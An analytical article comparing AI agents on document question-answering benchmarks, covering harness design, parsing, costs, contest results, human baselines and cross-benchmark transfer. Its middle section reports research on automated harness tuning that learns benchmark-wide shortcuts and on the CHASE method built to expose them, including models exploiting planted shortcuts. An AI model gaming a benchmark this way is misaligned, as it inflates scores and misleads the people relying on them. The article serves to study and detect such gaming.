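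Besides its own instructions and tools, Genie has text that ai_parse_document extracted from the archive in advance, while the agents in Claude Code and Codex apparently had to parse the PDFs themselves. Databricks reports in *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup* that pre-parsing contributes significantly to the 24-point gain, but doesn't say how much.

Databricks' earlier tests on OfficeQA Pro give a rough idea of the split. When three models stayed in their makers' harnesses and received parsed text instead of PDFs, their average score rose by 12.5 points. The company also ran these models in its own test agent on the same parsed text, which shows the effect of changing only the harness:

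| Model | Maker's harness, parsed text | Databricks' test agent, parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% (72 correct) | 57.1% (76) |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% (75) | 51.1% (68) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 29.3% (39) | 42.9% (57) |
| Average | 46.6% | 50.4% |

The average rose by 3.8 points, but only because Gemini improved so much. GPT-5.4 did better in Codex. A harness can suit one model and not another, so the average gain is a poor predictor of any particular model's gain.

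These tests suggest that parsing could account for much of Genie's advantage, but Genie is a different product from the test agent, and V2 is a different archive. Parsed text does not guarantee a good score on V2 if the search tool is basic. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of harness tuning, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the parsed V2 documents in a very simple harness. The search tool returned only passages that contained every word of the query, and it did not rephrase failed queries. Sol scored 27.0%, less than the 33.3% it reached in Codex, where it apparently had to work from PDFs. The two tests may have had different limits on steps and tools, so the six-point gap is only a rough comparison.

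Running Claude Code and Codex on the parsed V2 documents would separate the two effects. Databricks has published the parsed archive, so other researchers could do this.

### Why some runs cost so much

Fable 5's repeated attempts to parse documents made it about nine times as expensive in Claude Code as in Genie. The table shows the cost per correct answer. The figures for Fable 5 are approximate.

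| System | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 15.6% | $5.01 | $32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 33.3% | $4.70 | $14 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 46% | $37.36 | $82 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Genie | 60% | $4 | $7 |

Genie's cost figure leaves out the one-time cost of parsing the archive. Databricks gave a price of $178 for parsing the Treasury Bulletins, which run to about 89,000 pages. At that rate, parsing V2's 120,000 pages would cost about $240, or $2.67 for each of the 90 questions. With parsing included, Fable 5 in Genie would cost about $7 per question, less than a fifth of its cost in Claude Code.

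Long loops are expensive because a model has no memory between calls. At each step, the harness normally sends it the whole conversation again, including the results of earlier searches. If every step adds m tokens, the total input after k steps is

m + 2m + … + km = m × k(k + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 50 steps use about 2.6 million input tokens and 100 steps use about 10 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. Model providers reduce the cost by charging less for text they have recently processed. In March 2026, the discount was 90% for the Claude and GPT models that Databricks tested.

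### The Grounded Reasoning Cup

Databricks first used the V2 questions in June 2026 at the Grounded Reasoning Cup, a live contest in San Francisco. Databricks counts 11 university teams from the United States and Canada, although CIIR, the research center behind the University of Massachusetts Amherst team, lists 12 universities as selected. Under the rules, teams had from April 15 to June 15 to develop their agents on the older OfficeQA questions. Each team could use only the models of its sponsor, which was OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

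The teams received the new archive 36 hours before the contest, enough time to parse and index it but not to write many practice questions. They then had six rounds, each with 15 questions and 15 minutes to answer them. A correct answer took the average team eight and a half minutes, so agents had to work on many questions at once.

A correct answer earned one point, or two in the final round, and the first team to answer a question correctly earned an extra quarter point. Teams could resubmit three answers over the whole contest. The rules allowed people to help the agents.

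Teams answered an average of 41.1% of the questions correctly. Stanford won with 63.3%, or 57 of the 90 questions, and Yale came third with 49. On 18.8% of the questions, no team gave a correct answer.

The top three teams all scored above 50%, so given the overall average, the other eight averaged only about 35%. The untuned agents that Databricks ran with models available at the time averaged about 28%. Databricks warns that the two settings are not directly comparable, because the untuned agents had no time pressure but also no chance to adjust between rounds.

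Among contest teams that used the same model, the gap between the best and worst scores averaged 30.4 points. When Databricks ran 11 models in a single harness on OfficeQA Pro, scores ranged from 30.8% to 57.1%, a slightly smaller gap of 26.3 points. The agent's software can apparently matter as much as the model, although the contest also tested how well the teams coped with deadlines.

### What the winning teams built

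Stanford ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and added more than 100 "skills", which are written instructions for recurring situations. While practicing on the older questions, the team traced each wrong answer to the step where the agent erred and wrote skills to address recurring mistakes. Some helped the agent find the right table, interpret financial terms or format an answer. Others specified when to search the parsed text and when to go back to the original PDF because the text lacked context.

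In the first three rounds, a second Claude Code agent checked the answers. It extracted the figures again, looked for later revisions and wrong units, and corrected the calculation if something didn't match. These checks took time, and Stanford earned only two speed bonuses. The team then switched the checker off and earned 14 more in the last three rounds. The team turned it back on at the end to correct one final answer, and won by 1.75 points.

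The University of Massachusetts team, which led until 56 seconds before the end and finished second, prioritized speed. It used a faster version of the same Claude model and built a catalog of the documents so that its agents could filter them quickly. Three agents worked on each question in parallel, and another call to the model chose among their answers. The team's correct answers took an average of four minutes and earned 36 speed bonuses, worth nine points in total.

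Yale used Google's Gemini models and ran four agents of two designs. Two agents decided freely what to search for and calculate. In each of the other two, a planner collected the evidence and a verifier checked the sources and did the calculation. Another model then chose one of the four answers. It could not write a new one, so that it would not introduce an answer without evidence. If it could not decide, the system took a majority vote.

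All three teams prepared the documents in advance, and strong systems generally used literal search, often together with vector search. The contest does not show how much each part contributed, because no team ran its agent on the same questions with one part removed.

### Running an agent several times

Yale and Massachusetts ran several attempts at each question, hoping that at least one would be right. This is a form of test-time scaling, or using more computation on each answer without changing the model. Databricks tried a simpler form on OfficeQA Pro, taking a vote across four runs. The vote raised scores only modestly for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which worked from parsed text with file search and labeled vector search.

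A vote helps more when the wrong answers differ from one another. The next table gives the chance of a correct result from four independent runs when the wrong answers all agree, when they all differ, and when a judge that always recognizes a correct answer replaces the vote.

| Chance of being right in one run | Vote, if wrong answers all differ | Vote, if wrong answers are all the same | Perfect judge |
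|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 22% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 94% |
| 70% | 94% | 78% | 99% |

Voting across several runs can filter out scattered wrong answers, such as those from an agent that misreads a different cell each time. More runs don't help if the agent always takes the preliminary figure instead of the revised one, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Nor do they help with a misread digit in the parsed text, because every run starts from the same file.

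Voting helps only from the third run on. With two runs, a vote is no better on average than a single run, because the system has to guess whenever the answers differ.

In this setup, using four runs instead of one raises the cost per question from $8.10 to $32.40 for Claude, from $5.31 to $21.24 for GPT-5.4 and from $1.77 to $7.08 for Gemini. Four runs of Gemini are cheaper than one of Claude, but Gemini's starting score was eight points lower. The gains from extra runs are modest, so better parsing or search tools look like the better first investment because they raised accuracy more in the tests and often also cut the cost.

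A judge that examines the evidence can do better than a vote, because it can choose a correct answer that only one run found. But since the judge is also a model, it may accept an answer from the same wrong table the runs used.

### Rules that fit one question and rules that fit the whole benchmark

Stanford's method of turning failures into instructions is a form of harness tuning. An AI model can also do this tuning automatically by reading the records of failed runs, rewriting the harness and keeping the changes that raise the score. The new rules may fit the benchmark but not the work it is supposed to represent.

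Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bad rule. One is the task-specific shortcut, which fits a single question, for example by recognizing the question's ID and opening a particular document. Developers can detect it by testing the harness on questions they did not use for tuning, where the rule is useless.

A benchmark-wide shortcut depends on how the benchmark presents all its documents. In the text version of the Treasury Bulletins that the study used, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come immediately before a table. A harness could include an instruction to look for the unit only there. Held-out questions use the same files, so the rule would work on them too, and testing on them would not expose the shortcut. But the rule could fail if someone converted the PDFs with a different parser.

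Some rules raise the score without being shortcuts. For example, keeping track of the unit of every figure is good practice with any document. Relying on a particular layout can also be reasonable if the user's software guarantees it, as when a company always uses the same parser and the rule describes where that parser puts the units.

### What happened when the search results changed format

Zhu and colleagues developed a method called CHASE to find benchmark-wide shortcuts. It works in rounds, using GPT-5.6 Sol both to answer the questions and to improve the harness.

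1. A "Proposer" studies the results on 49 OfficeQA questions and edits the harness.
2. A "Challenger" looks for a change in presentation that makes the improvement disappear. It may change file names, document layout or the format of search results, for example, but not the questions, the answers or the content of the documents. A program checks that these stay the same.
3. The researchers test the most damaging change on 24 new questions.
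4. If the change removes at least 7.5 points of the gain, it becomes a permanent test. From then on, the method accepts a harness only if it loses no more than five points of its gain under that change.

The measure of damage is

lost gain = (tuned − initial score in the original format) − (tuned − initial score in the new format)

Subtracting the initial harness's score matters because a new format may make the questions harder for every harness.

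In the first round, the Proposer's harness scored 8.16 points higher than the initial one. The Challenger then changed the search tool to label retrieved text as context belonging to a table. With that change, the Proposer's harness scored 5.10 points lower than the initial one, a swing of 13.26 points.

These numbers come from the 49 tuning questions with two runs each. Out of those 98 runs, the tuned harness went from eight more correct answers than the initial one to five fewer. The change also passed the test on 24 new questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Its cause is less clear. The harness told the model to keep an explicit unit for every figure, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model had come to rely on the usual position of units and notes.

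In the second round, none of the Proposer's new versions passed the permanent test, so the method went back to the initial harness. In the third round, it found a version that passed and kept a gain of 4.08 points, or four runs out of 98.

### Five methods on new questions

The researchers then compared five harnesses on 76 OfficeQA questions that were not used in tuning and on the 90 questions in Pro V2. The five were the initial harness, Meta-Harness, HarnessCompass, HarnessEvolve, and CHASE. Meta-Harness tunes only for a higher score. HarnessCompass also applies fixed rules against overly specific edits. HarnessEvolve learns by comparing failed runs with successful ones, and tests each edit before accepting it.

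The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals. The reformatted scores follow from the averages that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Harness | 76 questions, original format | 76 questions, reformatted | Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 68.0% (59.2–76.8) | 64.5% | 27.0% (19.3–35.2) |
| Meta-Harness | 63.6% (54.4–72.8) | 64.5% | 29.3% (21.5–37.4) |
| HarnessCompass | 64.0% (54.4–73.7) | 62.3% | 26.3% (18.5–34.8) |
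| HarnessEvolve | 69.3% (59.7–78.5) | 67.1% | 24.1% (16.7–32.2) |
| CHASE | 68.9% (59.2–78.1) | 68.0% | 30.4% (22.6–38.5) |

Tuning the harness helped very little on the 76 questions. Each harness ran three times per question, for a total of 228 runs per harness. CHASE produced two more correct runs than the initial harness, and HarnessEvolve produced three more. The other two methods scored lower than the initial harness, though that could be due to chance.

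On Pro V2, HarnessEvolve fell from first place to last. CHASE scored 6.3 points higher, a gap that a paired comparison suggests is unlikely to be due to chance. CHASE's lead over the initial harness was only 3.3 points, or nine runs out of 270. The results therefore suggest that a good score on familiar documents may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but they are weak evidence that CHASE does better than the untuned harness.

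The large reversal from the first round also did not recur in any of the finished harnesses. When the format of the search results changed, the initial harness lost 3.5 points, more than any of the tuned ones. HarnessEvolve's lead over the initial harness grew from 1.3 to 2.6 points. So on OfficeQA, the evidence for a harmful dependence on format comes from one intermediate harness.

The evidence is stronger on Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts and could remove them all. HarnessEvolve outscored the initial harness by 11.7 points with the shortcuts and by 3.0 without them. CHASE outscored it by 5.3 points with the shortcuts and by 23.1 without them. Removing the shortcuts lowered the initial harness's score from 81.9% to 15.2%, so the model was already using them before any tuning.

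### The latest scores

The next table gives the most recent OfficeQA scores from model makers, Databricks and others. Each row differs from most others in at least two ways, so the table is not a ranking of models.

| Questions | Model | Harness | Documents | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's test setup | Extracted text | 69.0% |
| Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's test setup | Extracted text | 67.1% |
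| Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's test setup | Extracted text | 66.9% |
| Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Parsewise's Navi | Parsed with Gemini 3 Flash and Parsewise's own software | 58.65% |
| Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Databricks' test setup | Page images | 57.9% |
| Pro | GPT-5.5 | Agent run by Databricks | PDFs | 52.6% |
| Pro V2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Stanford's, based on Claude Code | Parsed text, with PDFs as a fallback | 63.3% |
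| Pro V2 | Probably Claude Fable 5 | Genie | Parsed with ai_parse_document | 60% |
| Pro V2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | Apparently PDFs | 33.3% |
| Pro V2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | CHASE | Parsed text | 30.4% |
| Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | Apparently PDFs | 15.6% |

The highest Pro score, 69.0%, is from the system card Anthropic published on September 1, 2026. When OfficeQA launched in December 2025, Databricks reported that the best agents scored around 40% on the hardest questions. This rise overstates how much models have improved, because the questions in the set were chosen based on which ones early agents got wrong.

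Anthropic does not consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5, so Opus 5's nine-point lead on Pro probably comes from the extracted text it received.

Reports of the same result can also differ. OpenAI reports 50% accuracy for GPT-5.5 on Pro and lists Codex as the product, while Databricks reports 52.6% for its agent run on the full archive.

Parsewise advertises a 29% lower error rate than the next-best system on Pro. That figure fits only if Parsewise's score is measured against its own revised answers (69.92%) and Fable 5's against the official ones (57.90%). When both are scored against the official answers, Parsewise's error rate is 41.35% and Fable 5's is 42.10%, a relative difference of less than 2%.

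## Comparison with people and with other archives

A low score can mean that agents are weak or that the questions are hard for anyone. Databricks and AGORA each tested people on some of their questions, and the two studies had opposite results.

### People searching the Treasury Bulletins

Databricks tested three annotators on 30 questions randomly chosen from OfficeQA Full. All three had helped write the benchmark and knew the documents, but none answered questions they had written or reviewed. They first searched the whole archive on FRASER, which sorts the bulletins by decade and has a basic search for keywords and section titles. Later, they answered the same questions when given the oracle pages. They had the same instructions as the agents and knew Databricks was timing them.

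The table gives averages for the three people and for three agents (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) at exact match.

| Setting | Solvers | Documents | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | People | PDF | 34.6% | 31.4 |
| Full corpus | Agents | PDF | 50.0% | 15.4 |
| Full corpus | Agents | Pre-parsed | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| Oracle pages | People | PDF | 51.1% | 19.2 |
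| Oracle pages | Agents | PDF | 71.1% | 5.3 |
| Oracle pages | Agents | Pre-parsed | 72.2% | 2.1 |

People were slower and less accurate than the agents in both settings. Having to search cost them 16.5 points, compared with 21.1 for agents with PDFs and 15.5 for agents with parsed text. (Databricks' earlier average of 50 minutes matches neither setting.)

People had already tried each question once before they received the oracle pages, which should have helped them. They still answered only half of the questions correctly, usually because they chose a figure that differed subtly from the correct one. The agents instead misread pages that any of the annotators could read, and they sometimes refused to answer.

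One solver's score of 50% on 30 questions has a 95% margin of error of 18 points either way, so the agents' 15-point lead on the full corpus is suggestive at best. The questions were also easier than those in OfficeQA Pro, where the same agents averaged 34.1% with the full corpus of PDFs. Databricks did not test people on OfficeQA Pro alone.

### People searching AGORA's collections

Guo and colleagues tested people on 40 AGORA questions, five from each of eight fields. They drew the questions at random, but accepted a sample only if each model's accuracy on it was close to its score on the full benchmark. The participants were graduate researchers, not professionals in those fields. They worked in a code editor with text search over the same converted files the agents used. They did not see the reference answers or any question they had helped to write.

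People answered 33 of the 40 questions correctly (82.5%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, answered 24 (60.0%). If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on this 22.5-point gap would be about 19 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. People got all five questions right in each of finance, law and education, but only three of five in each of health and technology.

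### Why people lost one test and won the other

People did worse on the scanned archive, the opposite of what the form of the documents would predict, since scans are a handicap for agents but hardly one for people. Nobody had to read a scan in AGORA, whose builders left out the 31,300 of 764,550 PDF pages (4.1%) on which the conversion software had failed.

Converted text let AGORA's annotators search every file at once for an exact string, using the same search program as the agents. FRASER's keyword search is cruder and probably relies on the kind of faulty text layer that Databricks removed from its test files. But the difference in search tools can't explain why people scored only 51% when they already had the right pages.

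The selection of questions probably matters more. Two early agents both solved 46% of the questions in OfficeQA Full, so a random sample contains many that suit agents. AGORA, by contrast, excludes every question that three models all solved. This lowers the models' scores, but it lowers people's scores only to the extent that people would also have found those questions easy. AGORA's human check may also have removed some questions that people could not follow.

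Effort may also have differed. Databricks asked its annotators to finish each question in one sitting. Guo and colleagues don't report how long theirs took, so some of the human lead could come from people spending more time on each question than the agents, which had to stop after an hour.

AGORA's agents also worked with very simple software. On a sample of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% in the benchmark's minimal harness and 68.3% in OpenHands, a fuller open-source harness. The higher score is within about 14 points of the human score, though the two scores come from different questions. In the MADQA study, where people and agents used the same search engine, people and the best agent tied.

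### AGORA's results by field

Guo and colleagues ran eight models on all 362 questions in the minimal harness. The table shows the five strongest models and five of the eight fields, with the number of questions in parentheses.

| Model | All (362) | Agriculture (71) | Business (50) | Finance (39) | Law (35) | Technology (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 66.2% | 72.0% | 41.0% | 51.4% | 49.1% |
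| GPT-5.5 | 54.7% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 53.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.0% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 56.4% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.9% | 43.7% | 42.0% | 46.2% | 51.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.1% | 45.1% | 34.0% | 38.5% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

The three smaller models scored between 3.0% and 11.3% overall and trailed these five in every field. Fifty-six of the questions were not solved by any model.

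The ranking of the stronger models depends on the field. Gemini leads overall but comes fourth in finance, where GLM-5.1 is first. Guo and colleagues conclude that the ability does not transfer across fields and that a test built on a single field would misrank the models.

Some of these reversals could be chance. In finance, GLM gave 22 correct answers and Gemini gave 16. That is a lead of 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of 22 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. The gap in business, where Gemini gave 36 correct answers and GPT-5.5 gave 19, is less likely to be chance. But the variation in GPT-5.5's own scores across the eight fields could be. If it were equally good in all of them, a spread at least this wide would occur about one time in five.

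The difficulty filter may also have affected the ranking. The panel used to identify questions that were too easy included GPT-5.5 and the two DeepSeek models, but not Gemini or GLM. According to a later audit, the filter removed no questions in health, law or technology and only six in finance. In these four fields, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by 95 correct answers to 83. In the other four, where the filter removed at least 24 questions each, Gemini won by 132 to 103. This reversal is consistent with the filter having removed questions that were easy for GPT-5.5. But GLM, which was also outside the panel, did slightly worse in the heavily filtered fields, so the filter cannot fully explain the results.

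Changing the harness can remove a model's weakness in a particular field. On the 13 business questions in the sample of 104, GPT-5.5 solved five in the minimal harness and ten in OpenHands, where business tied for its best field. Other models gained less from OpenHands or did worse. Across all 104 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 46.2% to 51.9%, while the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

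How the files are arranged also affects scores. Guo and colleagues gave agents all eight collections at once, first in a folder for each field and then in one unsorted pile. GPT-5.5 scored 56.7% with the folders, about the same as with the right collection alone, but only 38.5% with the pile. This model's score fell because the folder labels were missing, not because there were more documents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost six points with the folders and nine with the pile.

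### What goes wrong in AGORA

Guo and colleagues labeled every failed run with one or more of five causes:

- the agent skipped a document it needed;
- it opened the right files but took the wrong value;
- it ignored a requirement in the question;
- it ran out of time, turns or room in its context window;
- it made up an answer or forgot what it had found.

The first three causes dominate for nearly all the models. The main exception among the stronger models is GPT-5.5, which ran out of some resource on 89 questions, more than half of its 164 failures. The DeepSeek models almost never did. This may partly explain why another harness helped GPT-5.5 so much. Invented or forgotten findings affected fewer than 12% of questions for the stronger models but about 40% for the small ones.

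*AGORA* concludes that the difficulty lies in finding and applying evidence, not in computation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because none of the five labels is for calculation errors, so those errors have to be counted under other labels. On one question, for example, some models reported growth of 151% instead of 51% because they multiplied a growth factor by 100 without first subtracting 1.

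Correct answers tended to come after a low or moderate number of turns, and agents that kept searching until they had used much of their budget were usually wrong. Hard questions take longer, so this does not show that stopping earlier would help.

### Which features of a question predict errors

AGORA compares fields, but fields can differ in several features at once. Legal files, for example, may be longer than business reports or have fewer tables. Schimanski and colleagues tried to separate such features in the synthetic half of pdfQA by labeling each question on ten dimensions: answer type, answer length, need for reasoning, intended difficulty, text or tables, number of relevant passages, distance between them, their position in the file, file type and file length.

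Five open models then received each document's full text, and another model scored their answers from 1 to 5. The table compares a larger model with a small one. A minus sign means scores were lower for the second kind of question.

| Comparison | gpt-oss-120b | llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then tables | −0.36 | −0.72 |
| Shorter files, then longer files | −0.33 | −0.59 |
| Research articles, then financial reports | −0.36 | −0.58 |
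| Simple questions, then complex ones | −0.23 | −0.44 |
| Copying information, then reasoning | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Passages close together, then far apart | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Fewer passages, then more passages | +0.26 | +0.09 |

Tables and long files are the clearest predictors of errors, and the Treasury archives have plenty of both. The type of answer also matters. gpt-oss-120b averaged 4.88 on questions needing a long written answer and 4.21 on those needing a single value, although a lenient judge could account for part of the gap.

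Two of the paper's claims do not match its own results. Schimanski and colleagues write that scores fall when a question needs more passages, but all five models scored higher on those questions. They also write that models tend to fail when the evidence is in the middle of a document. Four of the five did worst when it was in the third quarter of the file, but three did best when it was in the second quarter, and the differences were small.

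The dimensions also overlap. Sustainability reports were the hardest file type for gpt-oss-120b, but they have only table questions, so their low score may have little to do with sustainability. More than half of the synthetic questions were excluded because their documents were too long for the models, so the results probably understate how much length lowers scores.

gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Qwen3-Next on the synthetic half of the benchmark (4.40 to 4.06) but lower on the human-written half (3.30 to 3.37).

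### GDP.pdf and its latest scores

GDP.pdf has the least in common with the Treasury's tables. Garre and colleagues collected its questions from professionals, and each question is about a PDF from the contributor's own work. They kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious error on it, such as a wrong answer, a missed piece of decisive evidence or an invented claim. Unlike OfficeQA, GDP.pdf includes some questions whose answer is not in the document, and the model has to say so.

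According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, the PDFs have 4,592 pages and the rubrics contain 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A language model judges each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Each model makes five attempts per task, and its score is the average pass rate.

This rule is severe. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.5 met 76.8% of the criteria but passed only 25% of the tasks. If it met each of 13 criteria independently with that probability, it would pass

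0.768¹³ ≈ 3%

of the tasks, so its errors must cluster on certain tasks. In a medical example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of 11 criteria. It failed the task because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype of the disease.

In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7% of the tasks. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol led Garre and colleagues' leaderboard with 35%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. In Artificial Analysis's separate runs of the same tasks, Gemini 4 Neon led in late November with 33.4%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 35% is about nine points, so none of these leads is secure.

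Surge AI and Artificial Analysis report similar scores for the models they both tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% with Surge AI and 33.2% with Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and 26.2%. Neither evaluator gives the models any tools, and *Intelligence Benchmarking* confirms this for Artificial Analysis' runs. But Surge AI sends the PDF to each provider's document reader, while Artificial Analysis prepares the pages and runs OCR itself.

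The builders selected for difficulty, as with OfficeQA Pro, so Garre and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not measure professional document work in general.

### What a Treasury score predicts elsewhere

All three tests have results for GPT and Gemini models, which allows a rough comparison. The GPT model is GPT-5.4 in the first row and GPT-5.5 in the others.

| Test | GPT model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
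|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, same agent and parsed text | 51.1% | 42.9% |
| AGORA, finance | 53.8% | 41.0% |
| AGORA, law | 62.9% | 51.4% |
| AGORA, education and science | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| AGORA, business | 38.0% | 72.0% |
| GDP.pdf | 26% | 17% |

The two models rank in the same order in finance, in law and on GDP.pdf as they do on Treasury records. The order reverses in education and science and in business, two of the fields in which AGORA's filter removed many questions. Two models are far too few to calculate a correlation, but the table does show that a model that leads on Treasury records can trail elsewhere. Large differences seem to carry over better, since AGORA's three small models came last in all eight fields.

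A model's score on one benchmark does not predict its score on another. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% on OfficeQA Pro in Anthropic's test and 27.6% on GDP.pdf. The two tests differ in their questions, tools and marking, so the gap does not show that the model is worse at professional documents than at Treasury records.

Among other archives, company filings are where a Treasury score is most likely to predict performance. In GDP.pdf's finance tasks, models take values from the neighboring column or the wrong note, and misalign tables that cross a page break. Agents make much the same mistakes on the bulletins. But filings also present other difficulties. One of AGORA's finance questions requires the solver to match a review of fund holdings with notes on individual companies, and to reconcile amounts in Chinese currency that the documents state in different units.

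Legal files require skills that OfficeQA barely tests. Garre and colleagues found that models usually cite clauses that exist, but often not the ones that govern the question. In an insurance task, models read the main promise of coverage and stopped before the exclusions that removed it. Models also quoted sections of deeds that later amendments had replaced, which resembles using a Treasury figure that a later bulletin revised. A good score on Treasury questions might help predict whether a model will avoid replaced text, but it is very weak evidence that the model will find the exclusions. AGORA's legal questions don't fill this gap, because each has a number as its answer.

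How well models handle scientific reports depends on the question. Research articles were the easiest file type in pdfQA, but the models received only extracted text, and the articles were computer science papers that were clean digital files from the start. In GDP.pdf, models did better on scientific tasks when they had to look up one value in one table or figure. They misread legends and plotted values, and failed to combine evidence from several figures. Few OfficeQA questions require reading a chart, so poor chart reading may barely lower a model's score on its Treasury documents.

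Better parsing also seems to help with documents other than the Treasury's. Reducto, which sells a parser, added its parsed text to the GDP.pdf tasks and reports that average accuracy rose by nine points. Reducto was testing its own product, as Databricks was in its parser comparison.

Even switching from one Treasury archive to another may change a ranking, as the tests of tuned harnesses on Pro V2 suggested. Switching to contracts or scientific papers is a much bigger change. So far, nobody seems to have run the same agents, with the same harness and marking, on both the Treasury archives and AGORA's collections.
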